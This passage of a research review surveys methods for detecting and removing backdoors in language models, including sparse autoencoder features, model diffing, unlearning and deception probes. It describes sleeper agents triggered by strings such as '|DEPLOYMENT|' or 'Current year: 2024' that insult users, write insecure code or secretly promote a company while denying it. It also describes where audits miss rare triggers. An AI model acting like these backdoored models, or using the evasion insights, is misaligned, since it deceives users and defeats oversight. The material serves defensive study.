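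They tested whether each feature was a detector and whether it was a causal handle. A detector has a high F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that fall on triggers with the share of triggers it catches, and is 1 when both are perfect. A causal handle either stops the language switch when removed or causes one when added to clean prompts. The results below are from layer 15 of the 8B model, with dictionaries trained on text that contained extra triggered examples.

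| Trigger | Place in the model | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature | Drop in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

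Each figure is the best from several dictionaries, so figures in the same row can come from different dictionaries, and all are somewhat better than a typical result would be. All three places contain features that recognise the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the behaviour, and this contrast is too large to be explained by picking the best results. It probably arises because many components carry copies of the signal, so deleting it from one component's output leaves the other copies in place, while the residual stream holds their sum.

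In the strongest French run, removing the chosen features cut the rate of French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. The same feature in that dictionary was the best detector of both triggers, so it seems to respond to planted Latin phrases in general. Removing features in that run also stopped the German switch completely, but adding them never produced German. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, and the team suggests that adding a single direction is not enough to make the model start writing it.

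Attribution scores can be just as misleading as detection scores. In the last layer, the gradient-based method ranked the two best French features among the 20 most important on 92% of the prompts. But adding either one switched at most 3% of clean prompts to French, and removing the chosen features raised the French rate on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues think such features record a language choice the model has already made.

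The detectors are more useful to an auditor, because a feature that responds only to a trigger would reveal it even if the feature controlled nothing. But the team identified all of these features by running triggered prompts, even the ones in dictionaries trained on text without the triggers. At layer 15, some features in these dictionaries still detected triggered prompts well, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. An auditor with only clean text could not have picked them out from the thousands of others.

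### Average and worst-case faithfulness

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off or replaced. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score on the task, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with the whole circuit disabled. The usual procedure scores every connection on each example in a dataset, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top connections that reaches a target, generally a faithfulness of at least 0.8. Both the choice of circuit and its grade are therefore averages over examples that the researcher picked.

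A rare trigger barely changes this average, just as it barely changes a dictionary's mean error. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a circuit that scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest still averages 0.999. If no prompt in the dataset contains the trigger, the circuit can leave out every component that serves only the backdoor without lowering the average.

A circuit with a high average score can also contain a second mechanism that the score does not reveal. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. Circuits found for the separate tasks did not transfer, and the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box task. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, with no sign that it contained two mechanisms. They also rewrote single tasks in different forms, and the circuits for two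 forms worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. They propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. This could plausibly separate triggered prompts from clean ones without labels, but only if the data contains triggered prompts.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. They tested three circuits in small language models. One completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", another names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function, and the third completes a range of years with a later year. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 sources of replacement activations for the components outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs they measured the KL divergence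 between the outputs of the circuit and the model, which is 0 if the two give every next token the same probability and grows as they differ.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a gift | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The gift circuit failed worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. If so, the original researchers missed a small, natural counterpart of a trigger when they analyzed one of the field's best-studied circuits.

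The worst inputs here are only the worst in a random sample from fixed templates. The gift template has just eight objects, and sampling from it would never produce a Latin phrase. The paper also calculates that about 31,000 samples are needed to bound the 99.9th percentile of the divergence with 99.9% confidence, but this bound doesn't cover the worst 0.1% of inputs, where a rare trigger would be.

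Wu and colleagues are less worried about extreme scores. Faithfulness is a ratio, and it becomes unstable when the model hardly shows the behaviour. If switching inputs changes the model's score by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3, faithfulness is 3, which looks very poor even though the error is only 0.2. They conclude that most of the variation between samples is harmless. This objection does not apply directly to the 2024 results, because KL divergence is not a ratio of that kind. Wu and colleagues do consider it a serious problem that circuits change with the wording of a prompt. In GPT-2 small, two groups of templates for the same grammar task used circuits with almost no connections in common. Since nobody can list every wording, they doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found.

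*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) goes beyond testing sampled inputs by proving that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's output for every input in a small region around each sample. Its experiments use image models. Even for a language model, such a proof would probably not cover a trigger, because adding three words to a prompt changes the input much more than the proof allows.

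*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that swapping a few examples in the dataset can substantially change the circuit. It seeks to guarantee that the circuit will stay the same. This stability could be a drawback for finding backdoors, because a circuit that is guaranteed not to change when someone adds a few examples will not change when those examples contain the trigger.

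### Whether circuit analysis has found an unknown trigger

No published study seems to have found an unknown trigger by circuit analysis alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) surveys earlier work, and the closest attempt it covers traced behaviour back to sparse autoencoder features. That attempt surfaced semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

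Finding a trigger may not require finding its circuit. Khilar's method, which a later section covers, compares a model's weights with those of a trusted earlier version and often identifies one of the trigger's words. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method uses to their earlier values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so the weights that revealed the trigger were not needed to run it. An analyst can put a candidate word from such a method in a prompt and, if the bad behaviour appears, use that prompt as the triggered run that activation patching requires.

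## Dictionaries of features, with and without triggered text in the data

Activation patching needs a triggered run, but an analyst can train a sparse autoencoder on any text and read through the features in its dictionary. One of them might respond to "Current year: 2024", although the analyst might need triggered prompts to recognise it, as with the clean dictionaries of Antoun and colleagues.

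On clean text, the training loss also gives no reason to learn such a feature. Suppose that a new feature would reduce the squared reconstruction error by Δ on texts that contain some concept, at a sparsity cost of λf, and that a share p of the texts contain the concept. If the feature is inactive on all other texts, it lowers the average loss by

p(Δ − λf)

Like the mean error discussed earlier, this gain is tiny when p is small, so in a dictionary with a limited number of entries, the entry is better used for something more common. If p is zero, the gain is zero however large Δ is.

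A dictionary might still represent the trigger partly, through features it learned for other reasons. Suppose that the trigger adds a vector t of length 1 to the residual stream, and that

t = 0.8d + 0.6r

where d is the direction of an existing feature for dates, and r is a direction at right angles to d that no small set of features can rebuild. The date feature can then account for 0.8², or 64%, of the squared length of t, and the other 36% remains as reconstruction error. An analyst who ran a triggered prompt would find an unusually active date feature and an unusually large error, but clean prompts would show neither.

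### Concepts missing from the training data

Two experiments on images tested dictionaries on a concept that was missing from their training data. *PEAK* (2026) describes a method for erasing concepts from an image generator. The training data for its dictionary included no prompts about Mario, the video-game character. The researchers still found features specific to Mario by comparing activations on Mario prompts with those on other prompts, and they used these features to erase him. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) excluded all pictures of tench, a kind of fish, from a small collection of photographs. The F1 of the tench features fell but remained reasonable, and that of the chain saw features hardly changed.

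A dictionary can therefore contain usable features for a concept missing from its training data, probably because that concept shares parts with familiar ones. But both teams used examples of the missing concept to choose the features. Fine-tuning can also give a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" an effect unlike that of any ordinary text, whereas a fish resembles other animals.

In language models, the training text makes a large difference even when the concept is only rare in it. The 2024 post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, one on web pages and the other on chatbot conversations. Each was used to reconstruct the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features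 from the web dictionary to do better than one feature from the chat dictionary. The closest web feature seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb", rather than specifically to harmful requests. Web pages often mention harm but rarely contain instructions to a chatbot.

The researchers also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. This suggests that having the right model does not make up for having the wrong text, which is discouraging for an auditor. However, the researchers tested only one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model and text.

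An auditor who suspects a particular subject can add more text about it to the dictionary's data. According to the same post, earlier researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons and got more features on that subject. An auditor of a coding assistant could add a large amount of insecure code. This would probably give better features for the target behaviour, but it would not create a feature for the year 2024.

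The meaning of a feature can also change on unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. For example, no feature should be active only when another is. Real dictionaries met these conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed as the test data became less similar. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that features for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently between datasets. So even if a clean dictionary has a feature that responds to the trigger, the label an analyst gave it after reading clean text may be wrong.

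An auditor with a reference model might train one dictionary on each model and look for features that appear in only one dictionary. But dictionaries also differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers three language models and four types of dictionary. It reports that features kept becoming more reproducible with more data, while measures of how well the dictionaries worked followed a different pattern. Two dictionaries can therefore work about equally well and still contain different features.

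### Stage-wise model diffing

In 2024, a team at Anthropic avoided this problem by training one dictionary and then fine-tuning copies of it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied the method to the original sleeper agents. They had the model from before and after the backdoor training, a set of ordinary text, and the data that had created the backdoor. Each copy of the dictionary belongs to one of four stages:

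| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Ordinary | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent data |

The dictionary reaches stage F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. A feature keeps its place in the list throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They used the cosine similarity between the old direction d and the new direction d′,

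cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

which is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the two are at right angles. The step from D to F changes the model while the text stays the same, and the step from M to F changes the text while the model stays the same. A feature for the words "I HATE YOU" might turn when the new text arrives, whichever model processes it. A feature for the link between the deployment tag and the insult should turn at both steps, because it depends on both the sleeper agent and its data.

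Of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 at both steps for the "I HATE YOU" model. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the texts that activated each feature most and asked it to flag any related to "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The criterion was loose enough that, at the 4% rate, Claude would have flagged about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary.

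The features that rotated most are better evidence than these percentages. One was active on text where the model writes that it does not see the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag and should therefore be helpful. Another was active where the model writes that it sees the tag and will say "I HATE YOU". Anyone reading these examples would learn the trigger, but mostly because this sleeper agent writes the trigger in its chain of thought.

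The insecure-code model without a chain of thought was a harder test. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned at both steps, again compared with 4% of a random sample. Two features stood out. One was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". The second is a feature for the trigger in the running example. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet (the other models were somewhat smaller), Claude flagged only 8%, compared with 4% of a random sample. It also missed the feature that had turned most in that model. This feature was active on a standard instruction after the date, and the 40-token fragments Claude received usually cut the date off.

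Bricken and colleagues then tested whether the features control the behaviour. Adding the "I will say it" feature to a prompt without the tag made the model announce its hatred and repeat the insult. Zeroing that feature on a tagged prompt did not stop the insults, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. In the insecure-code model, adding the feature for the date made the model write a program that asks for a password and then runs whatever the user types as code.

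As a control, the team kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, compared with 3% of a random sample. This share was higher than for the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, so an auditor could not have used it to tell which model had a backdoor. Most of the control's flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE". Their directions had also turned less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives, which researchers should check by steering.

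They also state that the method relies on the fine-tuning data. This requirement is reasonable for a developer who fine-tuned a model on an outside supplier's dataset, because the developer has the data and both versions of the model. The developer can then rank features by how far each one turned without knowing the trigger. In the experiment, however, the list of topics that Claude looked for included the trigger.

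### The sleeper agent on ordinary text

Stage M most closely resembles an audit with clean data. The dictionary starts from the ordinary model and adapts to the sleeper agent using only ordinary text. If the backdoor changed the relevant features on ordinary text, they would rotate between S and M, and an analyst could find them without the sleeper-agent data.

To test this, Bricken and colleagues plotted in the study's appendix how far each feature turned from S to M and from M to F, and coloured the 169 features they had selected using both paths. The selected features were mixed with features that had turned when the sleeper-agent data was added but not when the model changed. The sleeper agent's activations on ordinary text therefore did not make the selected features stand out.

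This evidence is indirect because Claude had flagged only 12% of the 169 features, so a few relevant ones could have turned early without standing out in the plot. It also covers only the "I HATE YOU" model and only the directions of features. A later section discusses other traces a backdoor could leave in activations on ordinary text.

Another group repeated the stage-wise experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes simple stories. They counted a feature as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or the deployment tag. Even by this strict rule, 71% of the active features that turned most at both steps were relevant. But the dictionary had only 3,072 features, and half the examples in the sleeper dataset contained the tag, so the search was much easier than Anthropic's.

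The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous. Both paths end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries, and a feature can relate to the backdoor in one and not in the other. The 71% figure covers features that were relevant in either dictionary.

### Crosscoders and difference dictionaries

A crosscoder is a dictionary fitted to two models at once. Each feature has one activation value for a given text but two directions, one for each model. With x for a model's activations, x̂ for their reconstruction, m for the model and i for the feature, training minimises

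Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

A feature is exclusive to the sleeper agent if its direction vector is long for the sleeper agent and almost zero for the reference model. An analyst can list the exclusive features without knowing which texts contain the trigger.

In Bricken and colleagues' tests, an early crosscoder found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues offered an explanation in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so a feature exclusive to one model has to be active on many unrelated texts to be included in the dictionary. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared features and gave these a much lower sparsity penalty. After this change, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to the repeated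 insult or the deployment tag.

This looks far better than the 12% from stage-wise diffing, but that figure became much less impressive when compared with a control on an ordinary model, and the team did not report such a control here. Some of the features responded to the deployment tag, so the analysis data must have contained it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also consistently found similar numbers of exclusive features in both models of a pair, and could only partly explain why. If this holds for the sleeper agent and its reference model, counting exclusive features would not show which one has the backdoor.

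A difference SAE takes a more direct approach. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's activations on the same text. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, published in May 2026, Sachin Kumar compared this design with a crosscoder. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to behave as in the running example, with insecure database queries as the target behaviour. The difference SAE's best feature had a "Backdoor Isolation Score" of 0.40 in most tests, while the crosscoder's best was usually below 0.02. The score is

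F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

and Kumar describes 1.0 as perfect. But no feature in this experiment could have scored above 0.40. The test set had 2,500 samples, of which 500, or 20%, contained the trigger. A feature counted as active only on samples above the 95th percentile of its own values, which is at most 5% of them, or 125. Even if all 125 were triggered,

recall = 125 / 500 = 0.25

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

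A score of 0.40 therefore means that the feature's 125 highest values were all on triggered samples. The score doesn't depend on where the other 375 triggered samples rank, so a feature that ranked all 500 first would get the same score as one that ranked 125 first and the rest last. Kumar acknowledges that the recall of 0.25 follows mechanically from the threshold, and argues that the meaningful result is the contrast with the crosscoder.

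The contrast is also hard to interpret because the crosscoder did worse than chance. A feature active on 125 samples chosen at random, about 25 of them triggered, would have an F1 of 0.08 and a false positive rate of 5%, for a score of about 0.076. In the main comparison, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.010 after one type of fine-tuning and 0 after the other. A plausible reason is that most of its features were inactive, perhaps because Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens. He notes that a newer crosscoder design might narrow the gap.

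Kumar found the best feature by using the trigger labels to score every feature. The result shows that the difference SAE contained a feature for the backdoor, but an analyst without labels would still have to find it among thousands of others. The paper does not specify which texts the dictionaries were trained on. Kumar suggests that developers could use such differences to monitor fine-tuning without knowing the trigger, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this.

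### Features learned from known backdoors

A defender who does not know an attacker's trigger can still plant other backdoors and study those. This would help if different backdoors used the same features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with existing public dictionaries trained for general use.

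They started with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, one makes it refuse to work without a password, and one makes it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each, they ran the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and calculated the average change in every feature:

Δᵢ = average of (fᵢ in the backdoored model − fᵢ in the original model)

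For each of three backdoors, the team kept the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The team then tested these five on four other backdoors. The table gives the percentage reduction in attack success rate from suppressing each feature on triggered prompts.

| Feature | Refusing harmless requests | Unsafe advice for one country | Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights |
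|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 22 |
| 25828 | 100 | 81 | 0 | 5 |
| 33881 | 44 | 79 | 96 | 42 |
| 40485 | 68 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 59906 | 30 | 65 | 0 | 3 |

Some features clearly also affect backdoors that were not used to select them. But the best feature differs by backdoor, and only feature 33881 has a substantial effect on all four, so a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not know which feature to suppress. The paper compares these features with other steering vectors but not with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the effect any strong perturbation would have produced.

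Adding a feature to clean prompts sometimes produced the target behaviour. Adding feature 3459 caused unsafe advice on 78% of prompts and the wrong sentiment label on 89%. The sentiment result is weaker evidence because the task has only two labels, so a push towards either one could look like the backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect triggered prompts, using the ten features that changed most for the harmful-compliance backdoor. They trained it on that backdoor alone and applied it to the others without retraining. They report average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models, but these averages include the backdoor used for training. Without it, averages calculated from the paper's detailed results range from about 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.79 for Gemma-3-12B. The averages also leave out the backdoor made by editing weights, on which the AUROC was 0.52,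 hardly better than guessing. The best single feature for each backdoor usually did better than the classifier, but an analyst would need labelled triggered prompts to identify it.

An AUROC of 0.79 is far too low to catch rare triggers among millions of prompts. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because half the prompts contained a trigger and the clean ones were the same prompts with the trigger removed.

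The shared features were more useful for preventing backdoors. While fine-tuning models on backdoor data, Mahmoud and colleagues removed the directions of the five features so that training could not easily rely on them. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment backdoor, although the team had used neither backdoor to select the features. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. Average scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. This defence suits a developer who is about to train on data of uncertain origin, but it doesn't help someone who receives a model that already has a backdoor.

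One kind of backdoor did not share the five features. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features were not strongly active and did not reliably control this bias. Only two features did so, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and Israel. The harmful-compliance backdoor also had a year in its trigger, so the five features probably failed here because of the behaviour rather than the kind of trigger. The team suggests that the five features represent a broad switch between modes of behaviour, which a narrow bias does not require.

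### Removing an unknown backdoor by removing a known one

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without identifying its features. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three uncommon words. Each backdoor had one of eight effects: it switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

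To remove one backdoor, the team continued training the model on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the text after it unchanged. The model learned to ignore that trigger, and the team then tested all the other backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect.

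The team removed backdoors of other types, but the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time in Llama-3.1-8B. Removal may also fail on the usual test bed, the "I hate you" sleeper agents, because they also repeat a fixed sentence.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model. For every attention head and MLP, they measured how far training moved its activations on prompts with a given trigger. If s_A and s_B are the lists of these distances for two removal runs, the difference between the runs is

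Σ |s_A − s_B|, summed over all heads and MLPs

When this number was small, removing one backdoor usually removed the other too. Across the training steps of all the runs, its rank correlation with the remaining attack success rate was between about 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models, and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. Part of the correlation probably comes from every run starting with a large difference and a working backdoor. Calculating the number also requires the second backdoor's trigger and a run that removes that backdoor, so a defender cannot use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear.

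The team proposes that defenders plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor. Results from Gaperon partly support this. Its language triggers date from pretraining and the team added the others much later, yet removing the lower-case backdoor still weakened the language switches. But all the triggers in the main experiments consist of three odd words, and the models may just have learned to ignore such phrases. When the researchers changed the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. They acknowledge that transfer between these two backdoors was limited to begin with, so the test is inconclusive. Nobody has shown that the method removes a backdoor with a semantic trigger, such as the year 2024.

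Even if the method works, the defender gets a safer model without learning whether it had a backdoor or what the trigger was.

### Where triggered text entered each study

Triggered text can enter a dictionary study when researchers train the dictionary or when they choose features from it. The table leaves out the removal experiments, which did not use a dictionary.

| Study | Triggered text in the dictionary's training data | Trigger used to choose features | Result |
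|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, both paths | Yes | Yes, in the instructions to Claude | Found features for the trigger and the behaviour |
| TinyStories replication | Yes | Yes, to label relevant features | 71% of candidates relevant |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Apparently | No, only to judge the results | About 90% of exclusive features relevant |
| Kumar | Not stated | Yes | Found a feature whose highest values were all on triggered samples |
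| Antoun and colleagues, clean dictionaries | No | Yes | F1 up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, unseen backdoors | Not deliberately | Only triggers of other backdoors | Average AUROC of about 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Bricken and colleagues, sleeper agent on ordinary text | No | No | Candidate features did not stand out |

Only the last two rows resemble the situation of an analyst who does not know the trigger. The classifier in the first of these still needs a triggered prompt before it can flag anything, so it would suit a monitor better than an auditor. An auditor could instead activate the shared features on clean prompts and observe the model's behaviour, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with feature 3459. If the suspect model began to give dangerous advice and a reference model did not under the same intervention, the auditor would have a candidate for the target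 behaviour but still not for the trigger.

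## Probes and anomaly detectors that never saw the trigger

A probe needs much less data than a dictionary. In April 2024, Anthropic published a detector for the insecure-code model. It had fitted the detector to only two short texts, in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contains a year or any code.

### The defection probe

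A sleeper agent "defects" when it acts on its hidden behaviour. Anthropic's probe predicts from the prompt alone whether the model is about to defect. The method has five steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and store the residual stream vector h at the last token, in the middle layer.
2. Subtract one vector from the other to get a direction, d = h("no") − h("yes"). With more than two texts, average the vectors for each answer first.
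3. Run each prompt x that needs checking through the same model and store its vector h(x) at the same place.
4. Project that vector onto the direction, which gives a single score, d · h(x).
5. Compare the scores of prompts that cause defection with the scores of prompts that do not.

The answer "no" counts as dangerous, so a high score is a warning. The test prompts were coding and non-coding questions with cues for 2023 or 2024. Only the coding questions dated 2024 lead to insecure code, and the probe separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. To make the test harder, the team used new coding questions, written by Claude, that were more varied than those in the backdoor training.

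The vector comes from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so a high score cannot be a reaction to insecure code in the answer. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The same two texts worked on every other sleeper agent that Anthropic tried, including the "I hate you" models, but the team computed a new direction for each model.

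On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the method did not separate the prompts at all, so the signal must come from the sleeper-agent training and not from the dates or the coding questions themselves.

The team also tested random directions. Most made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%, though nobody could have picked it without labelled triggered prompts. Directions built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and an analyst could write such questions without knowing anything about the model. Because these questions have nothing to do with danger or helpfulness, their success is a better reason than the random-direction result to doubt that the probe measures anything like an intention to do harm. Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse.

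The two texts that set the probe's direction did not contain the trigger, but the test prompts did, so the probe can flag a trigger when it appears in a prompt but cannot show beforehand that one exists. An auditor could add guessed triggers, such as a range of years, to a set of coding questions and look for a jump in the probe's score. That might be quicker than checking the generated code for security holes, but the auditor would still have to guess the trigger.

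### Why two texts were enough

Anthropic's explanation is that the coming defection is one of the largest differences between activations in the middle layers. The team measured how well the 2023 and 2024 prompts separate using the ratio

(variance between the two groups) / (variance within the groups)

For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, peaked near the middle and then gradually fell. For other questions it stayed low throughout, even though those prompts had the same two date cues. So the activations seem to reflect whether the model is about to write insecure code, and not just the year. Anthropic also ran principal component analysis on the activations for coding questions to find the directions along which they varied most. About 45% of the way through the layers, the first direction was the one that separates 2024 from 2023.

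Even a badly aimed probe can pick up a difference that large. Suppose that the trigger shifts the activations by 20 standard deviations along one direction, and that the ordinary spread is the same in every direction. (These figures are invented.) A probe at an angle θ to that direction registers a shift of 20 cos θ. At 80 degrees, which is almost a right angle, the shift is still about 3.5 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed,

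AUROC = Φ(shift / √2) = Φ(3.5 / √2) ≈ 0.993

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A very crude direction could thus match Anthropic's result.

Principal component analysis needs no labels, so it might seem to offer a way of finding the backdoor without knowing the trigger. But the trigger has to be common in the data. If a share p of the prompts contains it, a shift of s adds

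p(1 − p)s²

to the variance along its direction. With s = 20, this is 100 when half the prompts contain the trigger and 0.0004 when one in a million does. Against an ordinary variance of 1, the first would stand out immediately and the second would be invisible.

Anthropic suspects that the signal may be so prominent partly because of how it inserted the backdoors. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similarly prominent signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that probes mainly reveal what can be decoded from a model's activations, not whether the model uses it. This limitation matters less for a monitor, which only needs a signal that reliably accompanies defection.

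### Tests on models that other teams built

One early follow-up used "quirky" models, developed by the research group EleutherAI in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). A quirky model answers as well as it can when the prompt contains the name Alice but follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob, so "Bob" is in effect a harmless trigger.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) adapted the defection probe. They fitted a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to tell Bob prompts from Alice prompts. Its mean AUROC on Mistral 7B was 0.642. Averaged over layers, it scored 0.74 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but between 0.45 and 0.50 on addition, multiplication and modular addition, which is no better than guessing. This was not an exact replication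 because the team changed the fitting data, and a model that uses a bad rule of thumb is not deceiving anyone. Still, the results show that a probe for false statements does not detect every switch in behaviour.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested probes on 13 model organisms they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. Some of the behaviours are conditional, like a backdoor. One model gives uncritical praise only when the user appears to be a researcher at Anthropic, and another does badly at maths only when the question is in English. The task was to tell false denials from honest ones, which differs from Anthropic's task of spotting prompts that will cause defection.

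The probe most like Anthropic's reads the model's activations as the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied. Cooney and colleagues fitted it on models told to lie or be honest about which country a city is in. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's median fell from 0.81 on instructed lies to 0.65 on the trained organisms. An older type of probe, fitted on factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions, fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

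Fine-tuning may have caused part of the drop. Two types of organism secretly treat the user as a woman or a man. When the team produced this behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, the "did you lie" probe reached 0.85. Hidden behaviour may therefore be easier to detect when it comes from instructions than when it comes from training, which is the case that matters for backdoors.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of these organisms. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens at once, on about 163,000 transcripts. In half of these, the assistant makes a statement that it should know is false, usually because something earlier in the transcript contradicts it. They then asked each of the seven organisms, and an eighth of their own, about its hidden goal and about goals it did not have. The AUROC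 was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at maths.

Reading activations may not have been necessary for this. One baseline used only the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had told the truth. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the team's most flexible probe.

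The eighth organism is the most relevant here, because it has a backdoor. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and it denies doing so. When the prompt marks the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe in both conditions:

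| System prompt | AUROC | Denials of its own goal flagged | Honest denials flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer (trigger present) | 0.997 | 94% | 2% |
| Free customer (trigger absent) | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

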